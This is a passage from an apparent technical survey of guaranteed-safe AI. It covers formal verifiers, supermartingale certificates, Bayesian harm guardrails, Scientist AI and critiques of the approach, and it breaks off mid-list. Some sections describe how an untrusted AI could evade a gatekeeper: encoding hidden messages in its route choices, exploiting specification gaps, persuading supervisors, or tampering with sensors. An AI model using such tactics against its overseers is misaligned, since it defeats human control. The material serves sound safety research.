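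Some specifications, such as a limit on physical contact, are fairly easy to write, but a general rule against harming people is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and each situation a default utility. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) suggests limiting the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. That limit would cover a robot knocking a person over, but not a robot failing to catch someone who trips. People have to decide whether this is the right rule, since that can't be proved formally.

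### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if developers succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | judgements of a group of people | improvised tests |
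| 2 | learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | natural language that a black-box AI interprets | standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | handwritten rules for limited properties | randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | models proved consistent with the laws of physics | formal logic, with neural networks that recognise some human concepts | automated search for failures using inputs and outputs |
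| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | parts written by AI, all audited by people | the same search, also using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | the same, combined with a search for likely failures |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
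| 9 | | | sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC are both level 1 world models because they are trained simulators that nobody can read. At level 3, experts would have checked every cause and effect in the model. For the warehouse robot, the sentence "do not endanger anyone", interpreted by a language model, would be a weak, level 2 specification. A comprehensive formal definition of danger, written by hand, would be a level 6 specification. A verifier that puts the robot through a standard set of test drives is at level 2, and one that proves the chance of contact is below a stated number is at level 9. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above.

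The highest level isn't always a sensible target. For world models, level 5 means using no model and proving that the specification holds in every possible world. That can work for a program that must sort a list correctly, but not for a robot, because there is some possible world in which any movement hurts someone. Designers can also mix levels within a system, such as a rigorous model of the robot's brakes and a looser one of the people around it.

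### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple combined these components into a workflow for Safeguarded AI, a programme he was directing at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its current director, Ammann, explains in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* that the programme has since changed course, but the original workflow is still a useful guide to how such a system would work.

Experts in the field first write the world model and the specification with the help of AI. The AI might extract measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, turn scientific papers into mathematical models, or suggest corrections to inconsistent data. Teams of people then audit the result, which is essential because every later step relies on the model being right about what could happen.

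Next, an untrusted AI generates a controller, the network that will run the system, together with a certificate. A certificate is a mathematical object that takes little computation to check. If it is valid, that implies the specification holds in the model. In Dalrymple's plan, developers fine-tune separate copies of a frontier model to produce the controller and to search for the proof. They train the controller to be easy to verify as well as good at its task.

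A small trusted program then accepts or rejects the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues say that checking a formal proof takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code, which people can verify thoroughly. When the checker rejects a certificate, it can return a counterexample (a situation in which the claim fails) for the AI to use in further training. The AI's honesty doesn't matter at this stage, because a correct checker will reject an invalid certificate whoever wrote it.

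Once the system is running, a monitor compares the sensor readings with what the world model allows. If they conflict, the guarantee may no longer apply, so the monitor switches to a backup controller. It doesn't simply turn the system off because that could be dangerous, for example if the system is driving a car. The backup performs the task less well but has a stronger guarantee in a wider range of situations. It might only bring the car to a stop at the side of the road. Designers can also give the approval an expiry date, after which the system has to pass verification again or go into a safe mode. This makes the proof easier, because it only has to cover the time before the approval expires.

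Certifying a controller in advance means covering every situation it could encounter, which can take an impractical amount of computation. The alternative is a verifier fast enough to run during operation. It acts as a gatekeeper, allowing each of the AI's actions only if it meets the specification in the current situation. The gatekeeper has fewer cases to cover at once, but it must finish each check before the action is due.

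### A certificate for a water tank

Suppose an AI has designed a controller for the drain of a water tank. In the world model, the water level moves up one step with probability 1/3 and down one step with probability 2/3. The run ends safely if the level reaches 0 and in harm if it reaches 10, when the tank overflows. The specification requires that from level 1 the chance of an overflow is below 1 in 1,000. As its certificate, the AI submits the function

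V(x) = (2ˣ − 1) / (2¹⁰ − 1) = (2ˣ − 1) / 1,023,

where x is the water level.

The checker confirms that V is 0 at level 0, 1 at level 10 and never negative in between. It then checks that V doesn't rise on average when the water level moves. From level x, the average value of V after the next move is

(1/3) · (2ˣ⁺¹ − 1)/1,023 + (2/3) · (2ˣ⁻¹ − 1)/1,023 = (2ˣ − 1)/1,023,

which is exactly V(x), so the condition holds at every level from 1 to 9.

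A run that starts at level 1 has V = 1/1,023. Since no move raises V on average, the average of V over all possible runs is still at most 1/1,023 after any number of moves. V is 1 for every run that has overflowed and is never below 0, so the proportion of runs that overflow is at most 1/1,023, which is just within the limit. The same function gives a bound of about 3 percent from level 5 and 50 percent from level 9. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

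The AI could have submitted other functions.

| Proposed V(x) | Claimed limit on risk from level 1 | Average change in V per move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2ˣ − 1)/(2¹⁰ − 1) | 1 in 1,023 | none | valid, and meets the specification |
| x/10 | 1 in 10 | falls by 1/30 | valid, but too weak |
| (3ˣ − 1)/(3¹⁰ − 1) | 1 in 29,524 | rises | invalid |

The last function gives a much lower risk than the true one, but the checker would reject it because, at level 1, its average value after a move is a third higher than its current value.

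Checking V is easier than finding it because the checker can test each level separately, comparing it only with the levels directly above and below. To find V, the AI needs values that satisfy all nine conditions at once, and changing the value at one level affects the conditions at its neighbours. For this tank, that means solving nine simultaneous equations or noticing that powers of 2 work. For larger systems the search can be extremely hard, but the check doesn't depend on how the AI found V.

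Testing would be a poor substitute for the certificate. Showing that the tank meets the specification would take about 3,000 runs without an accident, as with the warehouse robot's risk of contact. The tank does meet the specification, but its true risk is exactly 1 in 1,023, so it would pass that test only about one time in twenty.

The proof depends on the tank's level rising with probability 1/3, so a monitor should count how often it rises. If the real probability were 40 percent, 100 moves would probably be too few to detect the difference, but 1,000 would make it clear.

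### Neural certificates

A tank with eleven levels is small enough to check by hand, but a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values. For most such systems, nobody can write down a suitable V, so researchers train a neural network to act as the certificate. Ammann proposes using neural certificates for problems where a conventional proof may be infeasible, such as showing that a neural network will keep a power grid stable.

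Training samples states and adjusts the network wherever V breaks one of the conditions, for example by rising on average after a move. But a network that meets the conditions at every sampled state may still break them at states between the samples. A second step therefore has to prove that the conditions hold everywhere, and only this step provides a guarantee.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) presents a certificate that proves a system will, with at least a chosen probability, reach its goal and avoid harm on the way. The proof has to include the goal because a controller that does nothing is often perfectly safe. In the tank example, x/10 is useful for this because it falls by 1/30 per move on average, so a run can't go on forever. Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three control tasks. It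 can train a controller from scratch, check an existing one, or fine-tune one that fails. The method requires a known limit on how quickly the system's behaviour changes from one state to the next, so that a verifier can check a finite grid of states with a margin that covers the gaps.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that change continuously, such as a pendulum that a neural network balances upright. The verification step uses interval-bound propagation, which calculates a range certain to contain the network's output for every state in a region. If every value in the range meets the condition, so does every state in the region. If not, the verifier can divide the region and try again.

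Controllers trained only for performance often can't be certified to a high standard, and developers then have to retrain them with little indication of what to change. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this by training the controller and the certificate together. The certificate guarantees that the system will reach its goal and avoid harm with probability at least 1 − 1/β. In the tank example, β would be 1,023, the ratio of V at the harmful level to V at the start.

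These results support the idea that an AI can search for a solution while a simpler procedure checks it. But most of the demonstrations are small control problems with known equations, and it is unclear how far the method will scale. A busy warehouse, for example, would have many more variables, and someone would first have to supply the equations.

### World models written by people and AI

The most direct way to get those equations is to write them, as engineers already do for aircraft controllers and scientists do for epidemics and particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could do much of the writing by producing probabilistic programs, which are computer programs that include random events and so describe what might happen and how likely it is. People can read such a program line by line, although making its predictions accurate would still be difficult.

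Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model of the world may be easier for people to audit than the AI's policy. Their example is chess, whose rules are much simpler than a policy for playing it well. The same may be true elsewhere, though they say this is an empirical question whose answer could differ between fields. Human behaviour is hard to model, since an accurate model of it would be something like a human-level AI. They would instead list the actions people might take, without predicting which ones people will choose. This keeps the model readable but makes the resulting guarantee more cautious.

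Dalrymple looked for early applications in fields that scientists already understand, where the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. He also wanted a common language for connecting models from different fields because events in one can affect another. For example, an epidemic lockdown changes electricity demand. Ammann has kept this aim, and wants software that helps auditors by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. As AI produces more of the proofs, people will need to concentrate on the specification and the assumptions behind it, because a proof checker can't detect mistakes in them.

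### A harm bound from many hypotheses

Where nobody can write an adequate model, a system can learn one from data, but a single learned model may give wrong predictions with high confidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes keeping many hypotheses about the world and basing the safety decision on the most pessimistic plausible one.

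They compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is safe, the others may outvote that member. If it instead adopts the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk, but it will often be far too cautious. The method therefore ignores members whose theories have become implausible given the data.

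Each hypothesis i starts with a prior probability P(i). After some observations Z, Bayes' rule gives it a posterior probability P(i | Z), which is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those observations. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior. It keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Let I_α be the set it keeps, i* the true hypothesis, and x the situation and proposed action. If α < δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

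P(harm | Z, i*, x) ≤ max over i in I_α of P(harm | Z, i, x),

at every time and for every x.

Suppose the warehouse robot has three hypotheses about an aisle, which had equal priors of 1/3.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Predicted chance of contact |
|---|---|---|
| People stay out of the aisle | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| People sometimes cross it | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| A shift change is about to fill it | 0.01 | 0.5 |

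For 95 percent confidence, α has to be below 0.0167. With α = 0.016, the guardrail drops the shift-change hypothesis and the bound is 0.05. For 99 percent confidence, α has to be below 0.0033. With α = 0.003, the guardrail keeps all three hypotheses and the bound rises to 0.5. Averaging the predictions, weighted by posterior probability, would give a risk of only about 0.01.

The proof uses the same kind of argument as the tank certificate. If the observations come from the true hypothesis, 1/P(i* | Z) never rises in expectation. It starts at 1/P(i*), so the chance that it ever becomes 1/δ times as large is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ · P(i*). This bound is more than α, and any hypothesis with a posterior above α stays in the set.

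The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and has a prior above zero, and that the system can calculate the posteriors exactly. The list can be infinite, but it must be countable. The observations do not have to be independent, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution, if no two hypotheses are identical. With enough data, the guardrail then needs to consult only the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, but this theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

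Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on an artificial gambling problem. In each episode, an agent made up to 25 choices among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. With equal priors on 1,024 hypotheses, 95 percent confidence requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent had few explosions but little reward. With intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the hypotheses' predictions. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. The theorem gives no guarantee in this problem once α exceeds about 0.001, so the useful settings and the guaranteed ones may hardly overlap.

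The method can also handle some uncertainty about what counts as harm. One hypothesis might define harm as actual contact, and another as contact recorded by the sensor. The data can't distinguish them while the sensor works. If the sensor fails or the AI tampers with it, the data will start to favour the hypothesis about recorded contact, because all the data come from the sensor. Until then, a small enough α will very probably keep both hypotheses in the set, so the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering, as long as the hypothesis about actual contact treats tampering as harmful.

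A real system would have too many hypotheses to rank one by one, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the bound with a neural network. They list the network's errors as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent will learn to exploit them. The theorem doesn't cover these errors. There is a similar concern about the critic in LeCun's design.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a larger system based on the same approach. The system, called Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories, written as logical statements in ordinary or formal language, about what caused the observed data. A second component, the inference machine, would use these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer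 to a question is true.

A language model learns to predict text, so it also learns people's mistakes and lies. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone wrote it, and to estimate separately whether the sentence is true.

The system is meant to be safe because it would have little freedom in how it answers. Each question has one correct probability given the data and the prior, and training would reward only that answer. A system that reached this optimum could not choose a different answer to influence people. It could also answer as if it did not exist, to prevent its predictions from affecting the events they describe. In practice, a network would only approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the approximation more accurate, whereas they think it tends to make AI agents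 more dangerous.

Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for an untrusted agent. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action will cause various kinds of harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. In the short term, the researchers plan to build this guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. In the longer term, they want to train the system from scratch, to avoid the tendencies that current models pick up by imitating people. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea.

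Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even if Scientist AI has no goals of its own, a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to achieve some aim and reporting the results. To guard against this, they suggest using another copy of Scientist AI as a check, along with security measures and laws. The proposal is a research plan, so it is not yet known whether training can produce a capable system with no goals.

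### Audited and latent world models

A model that people can audit has named variables and explicit assumptions. If the warehouse model assumes a maximum walking speed of two metres per second, a supervisor who knows that staff sometimes run can point out the error before the robot goes into service. Someone can then change the number and run the verifier again, as Deep Blue's team changed the weights for pawn shelter. A latent model such as LeWorldModel has no named variable for walking speed. A reviewer would have to train a probe to estimate it, and the probe might work badly, as the one for the gripper's orientation did.

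The choice between an audited model and a latent one also affects what a proof can establish. In an audited model, designers can define contact by the positions of the robot and the person, so a certificate can cover contact directly. In a latent model, contact is whatever a trained classifier recognises as contact. A verifier could prove that the classifier's output stays below a threshold, but people would still have to check separately whether the classifier recognises contact correctly.

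One advantage of latent models is that nobody has to write them. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from recordings, while an audited model of a robot arm and its surroundings would take experts a lot of work and still leave things out. Scientist AI would fall between latent and audited models, because people could read its individual theories but would rely on a network for the probabilities.

Even with an audited world model, the robot has to turn a camera image into a statement such as "there is a person three metres ahead", and it will normally use a neural network for this. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can specify safety for a whole vehicle even when they can't specify correct object detection. The world model could then include the possibility that the detector misses someone, and the verifier could require the robot to be safe anyway. The safety argument would still depend on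 testing, because somebody would have to determine how often the detector fails.

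## Checking what a safety certificate proves

To check the water tank's certificate, a program needs the function V, the limit on overflows, and the model of how the water level moves under the new controller. It needs no information about the AI that designed the controller. Suppose two AIs submit identical controllers with identical certificates. One AI's objective is to prevent floods. The other's is to control the town's whole water supply, and it has calculated that a good record with small tanks will help. The program is right to accept both certificates, because the tank will behave the same way in either case.

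A safety certificate limits a system's effects, relative to a model of the world, but doesn't establish the goals of the AI behind it. Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple and colleagues on the original proposal for guaranteed-safe AI, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She writes that these approaches are "not concerned with robustly guiding or altering the goals" of a highly advanced AI. They are meant to contain such an AI while still getting useful work out of it.

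### Why the proposer's goal might not matter

If a limit holds for every action the gatekeeper lets through, it holds even for an AI with bad intentions. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take this idea furthest in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and that only proof can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any task.

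A contained AI could hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. Suppose the warehouse gatekeeper would accept any of 1,024 routes for a trip. The AI's choice of route can then send 10 bits of information to anyone who knows the code. At 1,000 trips a day, that is 10,000 bits a day, or about 200 words of plain text. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The specification could require the fastest acceptable route and settle ties by a fixed rule. The AI could then only submit that route or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would limit how much information the choice can carry.

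She also describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which the gatekeeper needs to prove less. It verifies only that, a couple of steps from now, a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety.

For the warehouse robot, the backup controller could simply brake. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and chooses an action every tenth of a second. It covers 0.4 metres in two steps and another metre while braking, which takes 1.2 seconds in total. In that time, a person walking towards it at 2 metres per second, the maximum walking speed in the model, covers 2.4 metres. The gatekeeper can therefore let the robot continue as long as nobody is within 3.8 metres of it. This calculation doesn't depend on the AI's destination or its reason for going there.

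### Harm that a valid certificate allows

The warehouse robot's specification limits physical contact with people. A robot that stacks packages in front of a fire exit touches nobody, so its plan satisfies the specification. The designer can add a rule about fire exits, but other harmful plans will remain that no rule covers.

How much these gaps matter depends on what the AI wants. If it only wants to deliver packages, it will block the exit when that is convenient, and someone will probably notice and add the rule. An AI that wants to cause harm will search for gaps and choose one that people are unlikely to spot. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises against it, so a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning. The specification also needs to be more complete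 when people know less about the proposer's goal.

The world model can also leave out an effect. A model of the warehouse might include where people are but not what they believe. If the AI writes a note to the supervisor with each plan, it could use the notes to persuade the supervisor to relax the limit on contact, and every plan would still pass verification.

This is awkward because Ammann intends the approach for AI that may no longer be safe for people to interact with directly, partly because it could exploit human psychology. One commenter on her post asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work the AI could do if it were restricted to tasks where people can prove that a solution is correct and unique. In her post, Ammann partly accepts such a restriction.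 She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and she recommends it for problems such as managing electricity grids and supply chains. In those fields the AI's output can be a set of numbers for a machine, which gives it much less opportunity to manipulate anyone.

Safety proofs also often leave out hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the machines they ran on. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads the same memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps its contents, so even a correct proof can fail to rule out this attack.

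### The four checks on the specification and the proposer

A written specification passes the location check because anyone with access can find it and dispute it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to help regulators and the public challenge a developer's assumptions. The exception is a specification in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. People can read the words, but the rule the system applies depends on that AI's weights.

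The meaning of the terms in a safety certificate depends on the world model and the sensors. "Contact" has a clear meaning in an audited model, but "harm" is much less clear. Dalrymple and colleagues find that requiring a chatbot never to give harmful advice would take a very detailed world model, since advice can turn out badly for many reasons. Requiring it never to give advice that it believes to be harmful would avoid some of this difficulty, but would take a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs.

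The specification only gives the gatekeeper a veto, so it determines which actions the system will never take, while the AI chooses among the rest by its own criteria. A reviewer who knows that a route is one of 1,024 acceptable ones still doesn't know why the AI picked it. Ammann's uniqueness proof would change this. If the specification requires the fastest acceptable route and the AI has to prove that its route is the fastest, the written criterion fully determines which route the robot takes. The reviewer then knows what the route was selected for without knowing anything about the AI. This is the closest a guaranteed-safe design comes to goal verification, and it works only for tasks where people can define what makes an answer the best one.

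A proof checker is much harder to exploit by search than a learned cost model. A planner that uses a learned model to compare 1,000 plans is likely to find one whose cost the model badly underestimates. A correct checker rejects every false proof, even if an AI submits a million. But the search can still find errors in the world model and the specification.

The proposer fails the location check because, in Dalrymple's original plan, it is a fine-tuned frontier model, and no part of such a model is an explicit statement of its objective. The checks on meaning and control therefore have nothing to test. The proposer's certified behaviour can't substitute for a statement, since the two AIs with identical tank controllers have different goals. The gatekeeper reduces the damage the proposer's goal can do but doesn't reveal the goal.

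### When the model of the tank is wrong

The tank's certificate relies on the water level rising with probability 1/3. If the real probability is p, and r = (1 − p)/p is the ratio of falls to rises, the chance of an overflow from level 1 is

(r − 1) / (r¹⁰ − 1),

or 1/10 when rises and falls are equally likely.

| Real probability that the level rises | Real chance of overflow from level 1 | Compared with the certified limit |
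|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 in 1,023 | equal |
| 0.35 | 1 in 568 | 1.8 times |
| 0.40 | 1 in 113 | 9 times |
| 0.45 | 1 in 29 | 35 times |
| 1/2 | 1 in 10 | 102 times |

The checker accepts the certificate in every row because it calculates with the model's figure of 1/3. The specification requires a risk below 1 in 1,000, and even a real probability slightly above 1/3, such as 0.334, pushes the risk over that limit.

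If the designers aren't sure of the probability p, they can make the model more cautious by assuming only that p is at most 1/2. The certificate V(x) = (2ˣ − 1)/1,023 now fails, because V rises on average when p is above 1/3. The function x/10 passes, because its average change per move, (2p − 1)/10, is never positive when p is at most 1/2. This certificate guarantees a risk of at most 1 in 10, and that limit holds for every row of the table.

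The cautious model's guarantee is true but a hundred times too weak for the specification. To meet the limit under the same assumption, the tank would have to overflow at a level above 1,000 instead of 10. Measuring the inflow more carefully or fitting a better drain would be cheaper.

A monitor that counts rises might not detect that the model is wrong before the tank overflows. If the real probability of a rise is 1/2, the monitor needs about 100 moves to provide fairly strong evidence of the error. Runs that start at level 1 last nine moves on average and one in ten overflows, so the first overflow comes after 90 moves on average. It would be better to monitor the water level itself, as in the simplex architecture. If a second drain opened whenever the water reached level 7, the tank would be safe whatever the probability, provided that this drain could always remove water faster than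 it flowed in.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

The two most substantive critiques Ammann knows of are Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software. He mainly objects to the claim that it can give strong guarantees about what AI does in the physical world.

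Dickson gives the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in its design. They proved nothing about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have caused the computer to fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only around a fifth of the risk to software. Dickson expects proofs about AI to be similarly limited, applying only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the same argument from people who are very worried about AI. An AI might not behave as people have proved it will, because they might be wrong about how the world works.

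Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might contain only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the real temperature always does, any proof that relies on this claim is sound, even though the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. The tank with a probability of at most 1/2 works in the same way. Ammann adds that designers can often leave out fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat all the beginners it played, though it lost to every advanced player. She notes that nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber. The robot therefore shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that people can prove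 a limit on the model's errors, which a guarantee needs.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the scenarios in which people lose control of AI usually involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, it must also be possible to build an adequate model of it. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs to find only one plan whose results it can predict, whereas the guarantee has to cover everything the AI might propose. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to audit. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a written model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

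A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that cautious models can be feasible and still prove anything worth knowing. This is a fair challenge, because what was proved with the cautious tank model was true but no use to the designer, and the same could easily happen with a model of a busy street. The commenter also thought run-time monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for evidence that it is wrong.

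Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data a detailed model would need. To predict exactly how a new virus will affect a person, a simulation would have to start from the state of that person's body. In 2022, the leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. When Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

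Ammann thinks that only exact predictions require complete data, and that guaranteeing a virus cannot infect people would require much less. Researchers would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. The model would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres instead of a whole body. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

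Ammann's test would be much easier than simulating a body, but it still assumes that scientists can rule out an interaction between two proteins with near certainty. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs about the safety of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that about 40 percent of human RNA is still unknown. Even if the test worked perfectly, it would cover only infection, and a DNA sequence can be dangerous in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin.

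Some of the disagreement is about how much the advocates are promising. Dickson takes them to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied in a comment that this is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications may include probabilities and whose verifiers may produce an upper limit on the risk. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is worded more strongly, and *Provably Safe AI* (2024), by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, treats it as one strategy within the broader family. A limit above zero is enough for many purposes, but it has to be very low where a single failure would be a disaster. A DNA synthesis company that handled 10,000 orders a year, with a proven risk of at most 1 in 1,000 per order, could still produce ten dangerous sequences a year.

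Harm to people is hard to specify as well as to predict. Dickson's example is misinformation. A chatbot's developer can't know whether a user will post its answer online or put it in a political speech, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people care about. It can define which states of a particular system are acceptable, and a separate specification can cover how well the system performs. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest some much narrower targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These are easier because designers can list the pathogens or define the credentials. However, the list would not cover new pathogens, which are a large part of what people fear from AI in biology.

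Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door, and a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it at all. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a certificate to a specific system, which only works if people can trust the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues would build up that trust from simple components, each with its own proof, including sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. This could work for new equipment designed for verification, but it would do little for computers already in use.

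The replies are most persuasive for systems with a limited job in a field that scientists understand well. Ammann says the approach suits these systems best and is less suitable when the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. She also limits it to AIs that cannot discover new physical principles just by thinking, though they may be able to improve themselves or copy themselves to other computers. A more capable AI might know about effects that no human model includes.

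### What people have verified so far

The best results are in software. Ammann cites seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Its developers finished the main proof in 2009, using about 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of code. She also cites HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2012, and says it established that it is feasible to use formal methods to eliminate all exploitable bugs. Hardware attacks such as Rowhammer are a reason to read this as a claim about software, not about whole machines. Both projects took a great deal of skilled labour, which Ammann considers the main reason such work has not spread further.

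Chip designers routinely verify parts of their designs. One team reported in 2023 that it needed seven and a half hours of computing time to prove that a circuit for dividing double-precision numbers was correct. Companies still rely heavily on simulated tests to check entire chips.

Fewer results cover physical systems, and these depend on substantial assumptions. A proof published in 2015 covers part of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid mid-air collisions. It assumes that the aircraft follow the advice and have no mechanical faults. Manufacturers of self-driving cars use formal methods to check some components, but none offers a proof that its cars will not crash. Proofs about neural network controllers mostly cover small tasks such as balancing a pendulum.

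These examples illustrate the difference between a proof about a design and a guarantee about the world, and show that a proof can be valuable without covering everything. An attacker who can't break the kernel has to find another way in, and a verified collision-avoidance rule removes one cause of accidents even if engines can still fail. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using proofs alongside other layers of protection, and expect partial successes to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail.

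### Proofs written by AI

AI can now do much of the labour that made seL4 expensive. In the year before Ammann's reply, the best success rate on miniF2F, a test of formal mathematical proof, rose from 26 to 63 percent. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that success at automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in one year.

Tegmark also reported results for what he calls vericoding, in which an AI writes a program and a proof that the program is correct. This succeeded 82 percent of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny has a built-in tool that finds many of the proof steps, whereas Lean usually needs a more explicit proof. His team is using the method to build a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal.

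Even a 27 percent success rate is useful, because a checker rejects the failures. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one correct program 96 percent of the time. In practice an AI tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks, so repeated attempts would help less, but a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

Vericoding also offers a way to avoid relying on an AI whose goal nobody knows. In Tegmark's proposal, a powerful neural network writes a program, and people then use the program instead of the network. If the code is short enough to read, a reviewer may be able to apply all four checks to it, as with Deep Blue. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into code, which would make the method more useful as AI improves. But for many tasks, a readable program might perform badly or might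 not exist.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but he expects the bottleneck to be the models and specifications. He fears that AI will be able to help with those only when it is already dangerous. Ammann thinks this help will come sooner, from assistants that suggest parts of a model or look for cases its authors have missed. She doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because that would expose people to the AI's mistakes or its attempts to mislead them.

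People need to keep control of the specification because no checker can detect that it requires the wrong thing. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof takes one line. The specification also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would spot this omission, but a specification for a power grid could run to thousands of lines and have gaps that are much harder to see. An AI that wanted to exploit such a gap could do so with a correct proof.

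The same problem affects one of the most attractive uses of AI-written proofs, replacing old software with verified versions. Old programs rarely come with a formal specification, so Ammann suggests having AI infer one from the code and its tests. If the old program has a security hole, the inferred specification might include it as intended behaviour, and the AI could then write a valid proof that the new program behaves the same way.

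## Finding a learned search and giving it a new target

A gatekeeper limits what an untrusted AI can do but leaves its goal unknown. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has proposed finding the goal inside a trained network and replacing it, which he calls retargeting the search. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he writes that researchers often present an elaborate training scheme, then add that it would work much better with good interpretability tools, which show what a network is computing internally. He argues that anyone with tools that good could skip the scheme and set the network's goal directly.

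### The procedure

1. Train a capable network in the usual way.
2. Find the learned search, the process inside the network that does its planning.
3. Find the network's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue.
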